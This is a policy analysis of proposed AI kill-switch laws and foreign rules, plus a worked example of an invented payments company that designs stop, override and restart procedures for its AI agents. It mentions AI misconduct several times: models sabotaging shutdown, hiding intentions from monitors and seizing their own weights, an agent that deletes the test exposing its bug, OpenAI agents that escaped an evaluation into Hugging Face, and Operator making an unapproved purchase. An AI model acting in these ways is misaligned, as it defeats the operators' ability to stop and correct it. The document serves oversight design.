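OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule and its own conditions for restarting, so it can change either at any time. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the US government a say in those decisions. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

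### Which systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with computing power that costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the bill's definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of it becoming law, and every year after that.

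The revenue test can delay coverage by months. If a company released its first powerful model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December, the bill would not cover the company until January 2028. The bill's coverage of unreleased models is less clear. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, but the bill defines a covered system only by its cost. A lawyer could argue that once one product brings a company under the bill, its unreleased models count too.

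A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill also lists gentler measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring these gentler measures when writing the rules, although Anadolu Agency presents them as a graduated response. If the rules left them out, a company might have no way to slow a model down, and an official who wanted it slowed could only turn it off.

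### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
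- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Three of these can happen before anyone is hurt, so the bill would allow a stop at the warning stage. But none of the three can be read off a gauge, as a pressure of 95 bar can. Someone has to judge, for example, whether a model concealed an "intention", and honest experts could disagree about that for weeks.

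The fourth trigger is also very broad. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that revealed it, the agent has pursued a goal nobody intended, so on a literal reading this is a loss of control. A company whose agents carried out 50 million tasks a day and did something like this once per million tasks would have to file 50 incident reports with the government every day. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems, but not the definition of an incident. It excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, which might cover some missing reports.

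None of the triggers applies during red-teaming "or other structured testing". This exclusion is reasonable, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order whenever they succeeded would have a motive to test less. However, the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill began in an internal evaluation, and Anadolu Agency concluded that it would not necessarily have activated the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still pursuing the test's objective. The exclusion does not mention training, so it is unclear whether it would cover the September run, in which a model in training reached the internet.

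### A week without an answer

The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would carry it out "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

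Suppose the order arrives at noon on Monday 1 March. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days, until Monday 8 March, to answer, and the request fails if no answer comes by then. The company can petition a federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A company that received an order over a false alarm could therefore be offline for a week before anyone had to respond.

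The process may be even slower to start. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas a reactor owner has one hour to tell the NRC about an emergency departure from its specifications. An emergency order might therefore come two weeks after the incident, unless the Secretary learned of it some other way, as the public did with the Hugging Face incident.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model would lose about $1.4 million in revenue for each day offline, so it would obey. One that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more revenue by stopping than the maximum fine for defying the order. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court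 order as a business expense.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. It also doesn't require anyone to find out why the incident happened. The audit covers whether the company obeyed the order, and the report to Congress covers why the Secretary acted.

### Orders that expire

A rival bill has both an expiry date and conditions for lifting an order. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the version that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The bill clearly covers unreleased models,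 though its damage threshold is ten times that of the Kill Switch Act.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, expire after 90 days, and require a new finding for each renewal. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The FRONTIER Act limits how long a stop can last, whereas the reactor rules limit how long a plant can run with a fault. If a final order began on 1 March and nobody renewed it, the developer could run the model again from 30 May even if it had fixed nothing. This is a sensible protection against an official who leaves an order in place out of spite or neglect, but it depends on the government having staff who can produce a new finding every three months.

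*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three main proposals in Congress as of December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use.

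The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting limits in advance. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. OpenAI's leaders proposed similar shared limits in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the Act would require incident reports and impose civil penalties.

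Its weak point is the timetable. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to issue emergency halts would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model without a federal standard to judge it by, like a plant operator who has a shutdown button before anyone has calculated the safety limit.

### Europe's stop button

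The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, border control and running critical infrastructure. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a far more powerful coding model may not be.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For a system that runs water pumps, a button that froze every valve half open would not meet the safe-state requirement. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A loan officer who sees mostly sound credit decisions may learn to approve them unread, much as clinicians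 learn to dismiss warnings.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. It doesn't require logs to record anyone's reasons, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and show that a supervisor stopped the system at 2:14 without showing why.

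Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems, such as employers and banks. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At Citigroup, a limit was loosened 26 months before the error that exposed the change, so a log kept for only six months would have been gone 20 months before the error.

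Article 46 of the Act also provides for a full authorised deviation. A national authority can let a specific high-risk system operate before its safety assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life, and only for a limited period. In an urgent case, the police or civil protection services can start using the system without permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. This is similar to the emergency rule for reactors, but the consequences of a wrong judgment are stricter.

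These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those two dates. On that timetable, Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had a separate power to ask providers of the most capable general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusing.

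### Reporting without a switch

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Jonathan Tam, *United States*). New York's equivalent starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The California law has the company choose its own danger thresholds. The company can change them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. It must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require companies to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill did, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

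Newsom's administration has since moved towards emergency powers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November 2026 report recommending that state officials be able to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and end once the danger passed. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance with what it learned, whereas the Kill Switch Act would not use such lessons to update the rules. The report's recommendations have no legal force.

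| Measure | Limits set in advance | Leeway for companies | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Four kinds of incident; only one has numbers (10 deaths or $100 million in damage) | 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects | Incident reports; weights and operating records after an order | Audit of compliance with the order; report to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Company thresholds that meet federal minimum requirements | A chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, if time allows | Incident reports; every order goes to Congress | Annual outside audit of large developers |
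| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test thresholds, which the provider chooses | Temporary permission from a national authority | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Provider investigates serious incidents |
| California's 2026 law | Thresholds the company publishes | Company may change its framework and publish its reasons | Incident reports | No routine outside audit |

China relies on general rules for network security incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour. Within 30 days of dealing with an incident, an operator must submit an analysis of its causes, the emergency measures, who was responsible and the lessons. The deadlines are much tighter than the American ones and the review is compulsory, but the rules set no limit on how far an AI system may stray before it has to stop.

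In Britain, an amendment proposed in Parliament would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Such an order would work even if a developer refused to act or had lost control of its model. It would also stop everything else running in the data centre, which might include a hospital's records system or a bank's payments.

### The case against a government switch

The best-developed objections to the Kill Switch Act come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The 15-day reporting period supports this, since OpenAI's agents did their damage in much less time, and a company's own monitors will nearly always detect trouble before a government department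 does. But the bill would also require companies to have a working way to stop their models, which could help within minutes even without an official's order.

Even that benefit depends on the switch working. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals leave the evidence for a shutdown undefined and the procedures untested. The Kill Switch Act loosely defines its triggers but doesn't explicitly require a drill. The September run at OpenAI, where an automatic stop failed when staff needed it, suggests that a company could honestly report a shutdown capability that doesn't work. The Secretary's rules could, and probably should, add a test.

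Thierer also expects a "lowest common denominator" standard, where companies that might have competed on safety do only what the government requires. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act a floor rather than a ceiling, but she means that states could pass stricter laws, which doesn't address how companies would behave. She argues more convincingly that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Thierer's objection assumes that companies would compete on safety without a law, but OpenAI complained that its pause had hurt its competitive position, which suggests that competition often discourages safety measures.

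False alarms worry the businesses that depend on these models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about keeping those businesses running after an ordered shutdown. Suppose a week-long stop costs users $700 million and the disaster it might prevent would cost $50 billion (both figures are invented). Stopping is worth it only if the chance of disaster is above 1.4%, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the example vessel. If users could switch to an earlier version of the model at a tenth of the cost, the threshold would fall to 0.14%, so it would be reasonable to take this gentler measure on weaker evidence. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It requires an emergency order only to be proportionate to the incident, and does not mention the harm that the stop itself would do.

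A switch might also attract attackers, since anyone who could trigger it could take a widely used service offline. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would not put a button in a government building or give officials access to companies' servers. An attacker would have to break into each company separately or forge a convincing order. The switch would still be a valuable target inside each company, and the bill could have required companies to protect it.

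Political misuse is harder to guard against. Thierer thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". Under the Kill Switch Act, one cabinet member, whom the president can fire, would decide whether a model had concealed an intention. The same person would rule on the company's request to reconsider and could defeat it by not answering. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from disclosure, so outsiders might never see the evidence. The sponsors point to the duty to consult two other officials and to the right to go to court. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as meant for systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the fourth trigger is much wider. The FRONTIER Act's safeguards are stronger because its orders expire and the government has to prove its case.

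The same official could also fail to act, because under all of these emergency powers the government "may" issue an order but does not have to. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the AI industry, and that he signed a largely voluntary accord with its leaders in September. A Secretary who thought a shutdown would upset the stock market or help China could legally leave a dangerous model running. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress only when the Secretary did issue an order.

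## How would pre-approved limits and logged overrides work for an AI system?

Even if Congress passed one of these bills, companies would still have to work out who stops an AI agent, on what evidence, and what must happen before it runs again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

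Researchers have proposed most of the missing pieces separately. This section uses an invented company, Calder, to show how they might fit together. Calder takes card payments for shops and passes on about $1 million a minute. Forty AI agents maintain its software, including the program that looks up which bank account each shop's money goes to. Calder's rules come mostly from published proposals. The rules labelled as inferences borrow from older industries or fill a gap, and all the numbers are invented.

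### What the agents may touch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's environment that affect the risk of losing control of it: how important the connected systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. Calder can do little about the importance of the connected systems, since its agents have to work near systems that handle money, but it can restrict the agents' channels and permissions.

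*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) describes a way to choose the restrictions by starting from a specific harmful action and working back to the permissions it needs. In its example, removing two permissions stops a system from over-classifying documents and from leaking classified ones. The worst thing Calder's agents could do is send shops' money to the wrong accounts, which would require changing the table of bank details or the program that reads it. The agents need to read the table but never to change it, so Calder removes their permission to change it. They sometimes need to change the program, so a person approves each change.

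For everything else, Calder uses a scale from *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). Agents may read freely. They may change a development copy of the software on their own, but they need approval to change the live system and may never delete anything there.

The agents could break these limits even if they were told about them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Calder therefore enforces its limits in a gateway, a separate program that every request from an agent must pass through and that the agents cannot change.

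### Setting the limits

An agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding its permissions if nobody checks its work for long enough. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent reviews its own results after 10 tool calls (commands to other programs) or 5 minutes of work, not counting idle time. This takes few resources, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may misunderstand its review too, so Calder also wants a person to check the work.

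Calder works out how often to review an agent's work in the same way that engineers set the vessel's trip point. It wants an agent to make no more than 150 changes before somebody can step in, because its engineers could undo that many in a morning. An agent makes up to 2 changes a minute, so it could reach 150 in 75 minutes. The monitor may take 10 minutes to raise an alarm about a problem, and a stop may take another 5 to take full effect. That leaves 60 minutes of work between reviews.

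The 15 minutes are easy to underestimate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard analysis from other industries to a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. One danger it identifies is a stop command that arrives after the harm. The warning may come late, or staff may see the need at once but lose time to their own procedures. A company can make up for slow detection by running its agents more slowly. If Calder's alarm took 45 minutes instead of 10, Calder would have to cut the time between reviews to 25 minutes or halve the agents' speed, which would allow 100 minutes.

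Calder also needs enough people to do the reviews. Forty agents that each work eight active hours a day need 320 reviews a day, one per active hour. At six minutes each, that is 32 hours of reading, but Calder's four reviewers can each manage only about six careful hours a day, or about 24 in total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Calder could pause ten agents or hire two more reviewers. It hires the reviewers rather than let the existing four skim.

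The remaining limits concern warning signs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a circuit breaker that halts an agent and hands the matter to a person if the agent's requests are repeatedly refused. One refused request may be a mistake, but three in an hour suggest that the agent is looking for a way around its restrictions. Calder also limits the number of unexplained alerts. This limit is inferred from the reactor rules, which allow little or no time when several things fail together.

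For accidents, such as agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic breakers that act at once and reset easily. If the AI is working against its operators, he prefers deliberate steps that stay in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. He is writing about catastrophes far larger than anything at Calder, but the distinction is also useful on a small scale. Nobody knows when an alarm goes off which kind of incident it is, so Calder lets the breaker act first and determines the cause before restarting the agents.

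| Limit | What trips it | Automatic response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | Three refused requests from one agent in an hour | Gateway pauses every agent with the same permissions | Breaker from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*; pausing the whole group is an inference |
| Time without review | 60 minutes of active work | Agent finishes its current change and waits | Inference from trip-point arithmetic |
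| Unexplained alerts | One alert open for 30 minutes | That agent stops | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
| Unexplained alerts | Three open at once | All forty agents stop | Inference from reactor rules |
| The gateway or monitor itself | No signal for one minute | All forty agents stop | Fail-safe default from Gruetzemacher; the minute is invented |

### Pause first, or check first?

Many alarms go off when none of these limits has been crossed. Suppose the monitor flags an agent for leaving oddly long notes in files that other agents read. There may be an innocent reason. Someone has 30 minutes to find out, and has to decide whether the agents keep working in the meantime.

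Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *h* the harm per minute if it is, *t* the minutes needed to check, and *C* the cost of pausing. If the agents keep running during the check, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *t*. If they pause, Calder pays *C*, whether or not the alarm is real. So the rule is:

pause first if *p* × *h* × *t* > *C*

At Calder, a real attack on the bank details could misdirect $1 million a minute, and the check takes 30 minutes, so the possible harm is $30 million. A pause costs $100,000, mostly because the company misses that afternoon's software release. That is 1/300 of the possible harm, so Calder should pause before the check unless it is more than 99.67% sure that the alarm is false.

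If the alarm is real, Calder will have to pause after the check anyway, so checking first doesn't always save *C*. The formula leaves this out, and including it moves the threshold from 1 in 300 to 1 in 301.

| What changes | Pause first if the chance of a real alarm is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 300 |
| Harm is $100,000 a minute | 1 in 30 |
| Harm is $10 million a minute | 1 in 3,000 |
| The check takes 3 minutes | 1 in 30 |
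| The check takes 2 hours | 1 in 1,200 |
| A pause costs $10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A pause costs $1 million | 1 in 30 |

Calder doesn't need precise estimates for this to be useful. In the earlier calculation, where dangerous events were rare, about 1 alarm in 11 was real. Pausing for all 11 would cost $1.1 million and would on average prevent one loss of $30 million. Pausing would still be worthwhile if Calder had overestimated the harm by a factor of twenty.

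Speeding up the check helps less than it does in the table if the cost of a pause grows with its length. Suppose there is no release to miss and a pause costs $3,333 for every minute the agents are idle. The minutes then cancel out of the rule, and the threshold is $3,333 divided by $1 million, which is 1 in 300 again, however long the check takes. A faster check still saves money on every alarm, but it no longer changes which alarms justify a pause.

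The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an agent can send $5 million to the wrong account with a single command, the harm is complete before anyone has read the alarm, so the only useful pause comes before the command. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent should ask a person first if its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. This second rule ignores what is lost by waiting, which is reasonable for a $5 million transfer but wasteful for small jobs. Calder uses it before irreversible actions and uses *p* × *h* × *t* once an alarm has sounded.

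Sometimes pausing does serious harm. Suppose Calder has another group of agents that screen card payments for fraud, and shops cannot take payments while they are down. If a half-hour pause costs $6 million, the threshold is 1 in 5, and Calder would have to keep running a system that looked rather suspicious. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommended in *Deployment corrections* that developers and their customers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. If Calder could switch to last year's screening software at a cost of $300,000, the threshold would drop to 1 in 100. A fallback may therefore be worth more than a better monitor, even if it goes unused for years.

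### What a stop has to reach

Calder rents its model from an AI developer and runs the agents' program on a cloud company's servers, so no single switch stops everything. Perez counts six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to other systems, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them can leave work running elsewhere, as a halt from Control Room can, and no halt reverses a payment already sent.

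Calder's stop therefore follows a fixed order:

1. Hold all outgoing payments that depend on recent changes, and all software releases.
2. Cancel the agents' passwords at the gateway.
3. Block the agents' program from asking the model for more output.
4. Copy the logs to a computer outside the agents' reach.
5. Shut down the servers, if that is still necessary.

The order is an inference, because Perez found no law that sets one. It deals with the money first because that is the part nobody can reverse. It saves the logs before the shutdown because cutting the power can destroy them.

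Perez also warns that an agent that obeys anyone who plausibly orders a stop is easy to hijack, so the gateway has to verify who gave the order, and the agent must have no say in whether it is valid. Calder asks for a staff pass to stop the agents, and for two people with hardware keys to restart them. This difference is also inferred from the costs. A forged stop wastes $100,000, while a forged restart could lose that much every six seconds.

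The switch also has to work. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible and the system was an agent, the technical means of stopping it was usually missing, and less often the legal authority. The models' judgments are rough evidence, but they give Calder good reason to test its stop monthly on agents that are doing nothing important.

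### Deviations approved beforehand

Calder knows that some of its limits will interfere with legitimate work, and it decides those cases while nobody is in a hurry. The particular deviations are inferences from the reactor and bypass rules.

| Deviation | Who approves it | Expires after | What must be true meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours between reviews, overnight | Duty manager | One night | Agents change only the development copy |
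| One agent rearranges the live bank-details table | Head of payments and safety officer | Four hours | Payouts on hold; staff have copied the table |
| Monitor off for repair | Safety officer | Two hours | Agents may read but change nothing |

Nobody at Calder can allow an agent to edit its own limits or the log, or approve live changes while the monitor is off. No analysis covers those conditions, just as none covers running a reactor beyond its safety limit.

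An approval for the bank-details work covers exact commands. Under the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway holds the request and shows the approver who made it and why, the full command, and a preview of what it would change. The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the command, so it can refuse a command that the agent has altered. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot reuse it later.

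Deviations tend to accumulate. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a well-designed system could decay without anything breaking: staff grant one more exception, remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the workload doubles. Each step is sensible, but each weakens the system. The researchers had no data from inside a company, so this is a prediction, though Citigroup's forgotten threshold fits it well. They also found that the published safety frameworks and regulations name somebody who can widen a model's use but nobody who can narrow it. At Calder, any engineer on call can cancel a deviation immediately, without permission.

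A new model is a particular problem because Calder tuned its monitors to the old model's behavior. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the mismatch between the monitors and the new model appears on the day of the upgrade. Calder's answer, which is an inference, is that every deviation lapses when the model changes and the deviation's owner must reapply.

Some deviations should become permanent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues for more autonomy when an action is reversible, when an independent check of known accuracy exists, or when a decision has to be made faster than a competent reviewer could make it. It also argues that people who approve every action at high volume catch fewer errors than people who audit a sample of well-bounded work. On these grounds, Calder might well drop the hourly reviews of the development copy and give the reviewers' time to the live system. *Builder,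 Defender, Breaker* would have the company record each such increase in autonomy under the name of the person who decided it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends treating autonomy as a draw on separate budgets for money, risk and human attention, since a deviation that costs no money may still take up a reviewer's afternoon.

### Who may stop, continue and restart

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the most detailed proposal on authority, but for a much bigger project, a hypothetical US government takeover of the development of AI that matches people at every mental task. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty so that the model could not talk them out of it. The person who called the halt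 would have about an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the team would have to present a safety case to the board before training resumed.

She considers the risk that somebody might use this power for sabotage. Staff could instead submit requests for a quick review, but that might be too slow for a fast-moving danger. Calder can roughly compare the costs. Suppose a resentful employee needlessly halts the agents five times a year, at a total cost of $500,000 a year. If staff had to request a halt and wait ten minutes for an answer, each real attack would cost an extra $10 million. Letting staff halt the agents immediately is cheaper if real attacks happen more than once every twenty years.

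Her rule on longer pauses is awkward because it puts the burden on whoever wants the system to stay stopped, whereas on an oil platform the burden falls on whoever wants to resume. It is unclear whether the pause would end if the senior person couldn't be reached, for example on a plane. At Calder, the agents stay stopped if no one responds.

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
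| Stop the agents | Any employee; the duty officer must carry it out | Reason in the log within an hour |
| Keep them stopped for over an hour | Head of operations; after a day, the board's risk committee | If nobody decides, they stay stopped |
| Keep them running after a trip | Engineer on call and safety officer together | One hour at most; evidence attached |
| Restart them | Safety officer; after a confirmed attack, the risk committee | Cause found and removed; read-only for the first hour |

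The stop row follows Hastings-Woodhouse closely. The row on continuing after a trip is an inference, since the published proposals cover stopping much more fully than overriding a stop. The safety officer does not report to the team that runs the agents, so each override has an independent second approver, which the Challenger launch lacked.

People who have the authority to stop a system may not use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez describes how riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A junior engineer who has never used the button may hesitate in the same way, especially if each press costs $100,000. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drills modelled on a US government channel for urgent intelligence, whose exercises aim to deliver a message in under ten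 minutes. Calder has a different employee stop the agents each month, which also serves as the monthly test of the switch.

For the restart, Gruetzemacher insists that the company remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, because otherwise it would be back where it was before the stop. He suggests restarting systems in a safe mode to diagnose them, and Calder's read-only hour is a modest version of that. A playbook by the US standards institute NIST, in a copy on myctrl.tools, calls for preserving evidence, finding the root cause and setting criteria for returning repaired parts to service.

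Anthropic went through a similar sequence in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had pointed to a way round the models' safeguards, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it. The government validated the fix, and access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. According to Perez, no statute required any of those steps, and no law in force specifies who may authorise an AI system's return to service.

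### One alarm, two overrides

At 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon, agent 17 sends its third refused request in an hour for the table of bank details, and the gateway pauses all twelve agents with the same permissions. A full check will take until 2:40, but the software release is due at 2:30. The pause would cost $100,000, with $90,000 of that coming from missing the release.

The cause is harmless. Somebody renamed the table at 1:31 and forgot to update the gateway's list, so the gateway began rejecting requests that the agents were allowed to make. Nobody on duty knows this yet. The log shows what two different engineers might do next.

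| Log entry | Override A | Override B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Three refused requests in an hour | The same |
| Decided by | R. Osei, engineer on call, 2:22 | T. Brandt, engineer on call, 2:12 |
| Approved by | M. Lind, safety officer, 2:25 | M. Lind, safety officer, 20 seconds later |
| Reason at the time | "Table renamed 1:31. Refused requests match ones allowed all morning. Bank details identical to last night's copy." | "Known issue. Release at 2:30." |
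| Evidence attached | Database change log; comparison of bank details | None |
| Compensating measure | Agent 17 stays stopped; bank details locked against all changes | None |
| End | 2:41, after the full check | 3:12, when the override expired |
| Outcome, added later | False alarm; no harm | False alarm; no harm |

Osei's evidence comes from the database's own records, which the agents cannot edit. She puts the chance of a real attack at 1 in 10,000. Letting the agents run for the 15 minutes until the full check is complete therefore has an expected harm of $1,500, while missing the release would cost $90,000. Because her estimate is a judgment, the reviewer checks how far off it could be without changing the decision. The chance of an attack could have been almost 60 times higher and the override would still have been the right choice, even without counting the lock on the bank details.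 The review approves the override.

Brandt remembers that a renamed table set off the same alarm last month. He happens to be right, but he didn't check. Calder's records show that about 1 in 50 trips of this kind have been real, and without a check he had no reason to think this one was any safer. The agents ran for an hour with nothing in place of the limit, so the expected harm was $1.2 million. The reviewer finds the override unjustified, although it caused no harm and the release went out on time. It would have been justified if Brandt had first spent ten minutes checking the database.

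The reviewer also wonders about Lind's approval, which took 20 seconds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats how long people take to approve requests, and how often they reject or edit them, as evidence of whether their approval means anything. If Lind approved her last hundred requests in about the same time, Calder in effect has only one approver. The paper also describes a test in which staff add plausible but wrong proposals to the queue, blocked from taking effect, and count how many the approver catches. Calder starts running this test and changes the gateway to reject any override of an access limit without a comparison of the bank details.

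Both reviews lead to the same fix for the alarm itself, which is to update the gateway's list in the same step as renaming a table. Raising the limit from three refusals to five would have been easier and would also have prevented this alarm, but it would have given a real intruder two more tries.

These reviews look at single decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that kind of oversight from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. At Calder, engineers from outside the agents' team review the whole log each month. An outside auditor sees the figures that Carlucci and colleagues suggest for AI developers, including the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of open exceptions. The auditor could then find, for example, an exception that has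 been open for eleven months when none should last longer than a night, which no single log entry would show.

### The 2023 version

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed that AI developers prepare a set of "deployment corrections" for models they had already released. A company could block certain users, limit how often people used the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It would set the triggers in advance and automate the response wherever people would be too slow. The paper also cited Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

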